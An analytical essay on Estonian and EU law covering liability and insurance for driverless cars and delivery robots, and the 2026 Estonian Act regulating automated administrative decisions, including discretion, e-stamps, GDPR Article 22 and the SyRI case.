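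The existing system works well for faulty software. When a badly made tyre causes a crash, the motor insurer generally pays the victim and may then claim the money from the manufacturer. The same process can apply to faulty driving software, and the victim does not need to understand how the software works.

Liability is harder to assign when a vehicle is hacked. Luik and Kinkar think that in most legal systems the driver could plead force majeure, which would leave the victim without compensation from the driver or the insurer. The plea should fail if the owner had ignored a security update, because the attack would have been avoidable. But a careful owner might succeed, and the victim is unlikely to find the hacker.

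Luik and Kinkar rejected compulsory insurance against cyberattacks because it would cover only one kind of risk and force owners to buy several policies. They also rejected compulsory insurance for manufacturers, because an insurer's liability cannot be wider than that of the company it insures, so the state-of-the-art defence would often release both. A separate no-fault scheme for driverless cars would make a victim's compensation depend on what kind of car had hit them, and they thought it would also encourage carelessness.

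They would rather amend the EU's Motor Insurance Directive so that ordinary motor insurance covers the new risks. The insurer would pay the victim even after a hack, then try to recover the money from the hacker. The amendment would also make the "operator", such as someone controlling a car through an app, liable alongside the owner and driver. In practice, insurers would recover little from hackers, so all policyholders would bear the cost through their premiums, but that is still easier than one victim bearing the medical bills. The Commission does not have to report on autonomous vehicles under the directive until December 2030.

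The Kratt lawyers were largely right about driverless cars, with hacking as the main exception, but their conclusion is weaker for the grocery robot. Since 2021, the Motor Insurance Directive has covered only vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, or 14 km/h if they weigh more than 25 kg. The robot's top speed is 6 km/h, so EU law does not require the grocery company to insure it. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car can claim from the car's insurer, but one hit by the robot may first have to persuade a judge that the 35 kg machine is a major source of danger.

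## Automating an administrative decision lawfully

Many public authorities use software to assess a tax or grant a permit. For such decisions, the Kratt lawyers thought Estonian law had to change, because the Administrative Procedure Act was written on the assumption that a human official would decide. A few special statutes, on tax, environmental charges and unemployment insurance, already allowed an information system to decide alone, and the lawyers wanted the general statute to allow it too.

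Authorities had already automated some decisions. In June 2026 Helir-Valdor Seeder, a member of parliament from the opposition party Isamaa, asked how the state could calculate land tax and income tax with almost no human involvement if the law did not provide for automated decisions. Illimar Pärnamägi, who heads the public law division at the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, replied that the law had never entirely ruled them out, according to the minutes of the constitutional committee of the Riigikogu (2026). He said lawyers had accepted that a program could make a decision if the authority had a legal basis for it and no statute expressly forbade automation.

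On that view, the 2019 diagnosis was a little too strong. Estonia mainly lacked limits on automation, and the Riigikogu gave this as a reason for the Act it eventually passed.

### The felling permits

The Supreme Court's Päraküla judgment (case 3-21-979) concerned felling permits that an information system had issued automatically. The system did not check whether the trees stood in a green network, a set of natural areas that planners try to keep connected so wildlife can move between them.

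A program can make this mistake without malfunctioning, because it runs only the checks its designers specified. An official who forgets to look at a map makes one bad decision, but a check missing from the program affects every permit for land of that kind until someone notices. Since no official opens the file, the first person to notice may well be a neighbour who hears the trees being felled.

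The court did not treat automation as unlawful in itself. It left open whether important decisions made with more complex technology, such as self-learning algorithms, might sometimes need their own statutory authorisation, even where EU data protection law did not require one. The University of Tartu's law faculty quoted this passage in *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026), its opinion on the draft of the new law.

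Ivo Pilving, who chairs the Supreme Court's administrative law chamber, and Monika Mikiver wrote about algorithmic decisions in the Estonian courts' yearbook for 2019. They warned that many legal rules do not reduce to unambiguous variables, which suggests that full automation is safest where the facts are already in a register and the statute attaches a single result to them. The number of children a parent has is such a fact, but the effect of felling trees on a green network is not. Tartu Ülikool cites their article when discussing "black box" systems, which even the authority using them may only partly understand.

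### Whether software may exercise discretion

The government first tried to change the general statute in 2022 with bill 634 SE, which lapsed when the parliament's term ended. In late 2025 the ministry sent out a new draft for consultation, and this became bill 866 SE.

The consultation draft let any authority with the power to make a decision leave it to a program, even if the decision involved discretion or undefined legal concepts. The ministry argued in its explanatory memorandum that software can exercise discretion if someone has laid down the considerations as rules beforehand. For example, it said a system could weigh whether to charge interest on a late tax payment if it had data on how late the payment was, whether this had happened before and the taxpayer's history.

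The University of Tartu objected that an automated decision is a different kind of decision from an official's. An official classifies the facts legally, weighs them and explains why some mattered and others did not, whereas a program sorts the case into a category that someone defined in advance. With machine learning in particular, the authority may be able to say which parameters the system applied, but not why they were relevant to this taxpayer.

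The interest example supports the faculty more than the ministry. Suppose the rule is to waive interest when a payment is less than a week late and the taxpayer has paid on time for three years. Whoever wrote that rule has already exercised the discretion for all late payers. This may well be fairer than leaving the choice to forty officials with different temperaments. But the law also gives officials discretion so that they can consider individual circumstances the tax database doesn't record, such as a taxpayer paying three weeks late because she was in intensive care.

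Before sending the bill to parliament, the government made a concession to critics by adding a paragraph that barred software from deciding cases involving discretion or undefined legal concepts unless a special statute allowed it. Isamaa wanted to ban automation in all such cases. Seeder told the committee on 2 June that the law should explicitly require a human to make discretionary decisions.

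Pärnamägi replied that such a ban would probably stop authorities from automating most of their decisions. He had no statistics, but he believed most administrative acts involve discretion or undefined legal concepts. Seeder largely agreed with this estimate but still wanted the principle in the law as a clear starting point for later development.

Pilving also opposed the ban, according to the Riigikogu minutes. He said that discretionary decisions range from political choices to felling permits, where systems already handle some of the considerations, and that officials also follow instructions rather than decide from scratch. Some European countries have restrictions like the one Isamaa wanted, but Estonia had been bolder, and he thought it could lose that lead by setting too many limits. He said Estonia should be "moderately bold". He cared less about whether a person or a machine decides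 than about whether the people affected can be heard and make their arguments.

Felling permits are an awkward example after Päraküla. They show that a system can handle some of the considerations, and also what happens when it leaves one out. A right to be heard helps, because a neighbour who knows that a case is open can mention the green network even if the program leaves it out.

By then the ministry itself wanted to drop undefined legal concepts from the restriction. Pärnamägi pointed out that "undefined legal concept" is a rather undefined term. Even a plain word such as "document" leaves some room for interpretation, so almost any automated decision could have led to a dispute about whether the restriction applied.

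According to the minutes (Riigikogu, 2026), the committee voted on 4 June to allow decisions that require discretion to be made without the direct intervention of a person acting for the authority only in the cases and under the procedure set out in a special statute. Six members voted for this and one abstained. Isamaa's proposed ban then failed by 6 votes to 1.

The successive versions also differed on the e-stamp, a digital seal that ties a document to the authority that issued it.

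| Version | Discretion | Undefined legal concepts | E-stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation draft, late 2025 | Software may decide | Software may decide | Required |
| Bill sent to parliament, 2026 | Only under a special statute | Only under a special statute | No separate rule |
| Isamaa's amendment | Never | Never | No change |
| Committee's text, June 2026 | Only under a special statute | Software may decide | Required, with an exception |

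The full parliament passed the Act on 17 June by 46 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions, according to the Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026).

The line between the two kinds of judgment is convenient for drafting but does not match how hard a decision is. An authority may now let a program determine whether a leaning garden wall is a "danger", which can take expertise, but may not let it choose between an order and a friendly letter, which is often easy. Pärnamägi's "document" example explains why parliament did not want to restrict every vague word, but it does little to justify treating "danger" or "overriding public interest" the same way.

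The rule on discretion also has no effect on its own. Pärnamägi confirmed to Seeder that someone will have to go through the sectoral statutes one by one and add the decisions that software is allowed to make. The main debate about machine discretion will therefore be over future bills on forestry, benefits and building, which may get less scrutiny.

### Two decisions under the new rules

A program may issue a motor vehicle tax assessment of €180 because the tax authority has no choice to make. The amount follows from the statute and the data in the register.

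The order about the wall is discretionary, so an official has to decide unless a special statute provides for automated orders. The city can still use software to estimate the tilt from photographs and draft the order, since the restriction covers only decisions made without an official's "direct intervention". The city could therefore get around the restriction by having an official approve 200 drafts in a morning, who would intervene in each decision but hardly exercise any discretion.

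Now suppose that parliament does allow automated orders for dangerous walls, so that both decisions can go ahead without an official.

The authority must tell the people involved that they have a right to be heard and can contact a person acting on its behalf. The bill originally gave these rights to a participant "or" an applicant, and the committee changed "or" to "and" so that the authority has to inform both. With a felling permit, the forest owner is the applicant and a neighbour may be another participant. A car owner might use the contact to explain that she sold the car in January and the buyer never registered it. The owner of a wall might say that a builder is coming on Thursday, which is a good reason to send a letter instead of an order.

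**Reasons.** Under the consultation draft, an automated decision had to name the databases and information systems used to make it. That is nearly enough for the car's owner, who can look up the entry and check whether it is right. But the wall's owner needs to know why the city thought the wall dangerous and why a letter would not have been enough, and he can't learn either from the name of a photograph archive. The Riigikogu describes a broader aim of giving clear notice of how the automated procedure works, so that people know why an authority made a decision about them and how they can challenge it. The Act amends both the Public Information Act and the Administrative Procedure Act.

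**The e-stamp** was the Supreme Court's main concern, and the committee spent much of both meetings on it. Pilving gave the example of a parent who applies for a kindergarten place and may miss the deadline for challenging the final decision because it looks like ordinary correspondence. A stamp also lets people prove later that a decision is genuine. Stefan Vingerfeld, an adviser at the court, added that it can show when the authority issued the decision and that nobody has changed the text since.

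The ministry had removed the stamp provision from the bill because section 27 of the Administrative Procedure Act already covered electronic documents. It also noted that many decisions now exist first as data. Pärnamägi showed the committee a motor vehicle tax decision in the information system, with its content, addressee, date and payment deadlines. The decision was already valid in that form, and the system added a stamp only when someone downloaded it as a file. Requiring more could mean considerable development work, and nobody had assessed the effects in detail.

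The compromise requires a stamp unless the law allows the authority to notify the person informally. Informal notice is more common for decisions that benefit someone, so the exception is unlikely to cover a tax bill or a demolition order. Priit Sibul of Isamaa voted against the compromise, preferring the bill as it stood.

The new sentence does not settle when the system must add the stamp. Ando Kiviberg, the committee's chair, had pointed out that a stamp added at download may not show when the authority made the decision. If the car's owner downloads her assessment in October, the stamp proves what the file contained then, but not what the database held in February. Pärnamägi answered that the decision must state its own date anyway and that falsifying it is a crime. His answer addresses a dishonest official, but an update that accidentally overwrites old records is a more likely problem.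 In that case, the owner depends on the security of the database.

### Data protection and the constitution

Both decisions also have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A country may permit such decisions by law if that law includes suitable measures to protect people's rights and interests. A company that owns a forest cannot rely on Article 22, because the regulation protects only human beings. The Supreme Court's remark about self-learning algorithms could matter in such a company's case.

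The University of Tartu doubted that the draft met this condition. Under the draft, people would be told that they could contact an official, but the safeguard is meant to ensure that someone reviews the decision. The ministry's memorandum did say that a human must check an automated decision if the person affected asks, but a memorandum does not have the force of a statute. The university also thought that "suitable" measures should depend on what the authority is automating, because suspending a business licence can do more damage than refusing a small grant.

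The faculty is persuasive on this last point, but less so in its reading of the minimum safeguards. Article 22(3) expressly guarantees human intervention when automation is based on a contract or consent. When it is based on a statute, the regulation lets the legislature choose the safeguards, though the preamble recommends human contact, an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision.

The draft also let authorities base automated decisions on sensitive data, such as health records, if the person consented. The faculty replied that consent to a public authority is rarely freely given. Someone who urgently needs a disability benefit, for example, is likely to agree to whatever the form asks.

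The faculty's most basic objection was constitutional. Under section 3 of the Estonian constitution, the state may exercise power only on the basis of law, and the more a measure intrudes on people's rights, the more precise that law must be. The faculty argued that a single clause for all authorities and all technologies only appeared to meet this requirement, because each authority would decide for itself how far to automate. It also complained that the ministry had not estimated the cost of running such systems securely or the risk of attacks on them.

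The faculty cited SyRI as a warning. This Dutch system combined data from many state bodies to find people who might be abusing benefits or taxes. In February 2020 the district court of The Hague ruled that SyRI violated the right to private life because people could not find out which risk indicators it used and the law gave the state too much freedom to link data. The opinion also connects SyRI with children being taken from their families, but that harm is usually associated with a separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits.

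SyRI had a basis in statute, so the case shows that a vague law may not be enough. The comparison is weaker for a car owner, who knows exactly which data the tax authority uses and what follows from them. A system that compares drone images with several registers to find people to inspect is much closer to SyRI. A general clause on automated procedure is a weak basis for such a system, even if the authority has no discretion over any order that follows. The restriction added after the consultation answers the faculty's objection for discretionary decisions but does not cover this kind of search. High-risk AI systems must also meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

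Parliament paid little attention to these points. The committee had invited comments from the university, the Data Protection Inspectorate, the Chancellor of Justice and the association of municipalities, but only the Supreme Court replied. The faculty had sent its opinion to the ministry in February, after the deadline. The committee did not discuss Article 22 at either June meeting.

Much therefore depends on people noticing errors and objecting to them. On the day it passed the Act, the Riigikogu raised the fees for appeals to administrative courts by an average of 200%, but kept financial aid for poorer people. A car owner who thinks the system has overcharged her by €40 can still ask an official to review her case, but the higher fees make going to court over that amount even less worthwhile.
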